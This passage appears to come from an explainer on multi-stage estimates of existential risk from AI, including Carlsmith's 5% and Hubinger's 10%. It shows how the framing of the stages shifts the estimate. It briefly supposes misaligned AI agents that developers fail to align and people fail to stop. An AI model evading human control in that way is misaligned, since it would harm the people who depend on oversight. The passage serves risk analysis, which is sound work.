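The choice of stages also affects the estimate. Someone who lists many things that must all go wrong will usually get a low risk. The five checkpoints described earlier, each with an even chance of failure, gave about 3%. A pessimist could instead list five things that must all go right, such as solving alignment and keeping criminals away from the strongest models. If each had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 33%, leaving a risk of about 67%.

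So Carlsmith's 5%, like Hubinger's 10%, is a judgment, not a measurement. The two are further apart than they look, because Hubinger gives a higher chance to a narrower outcome and places it decades sooner. Carlsmith's version lets people see where they disagree and change one step when they learn something new. For example, someone now certain that highly capable agents will exist by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total only from about 5% to about 8%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can align such agents and whether people could stop misaligned ones.
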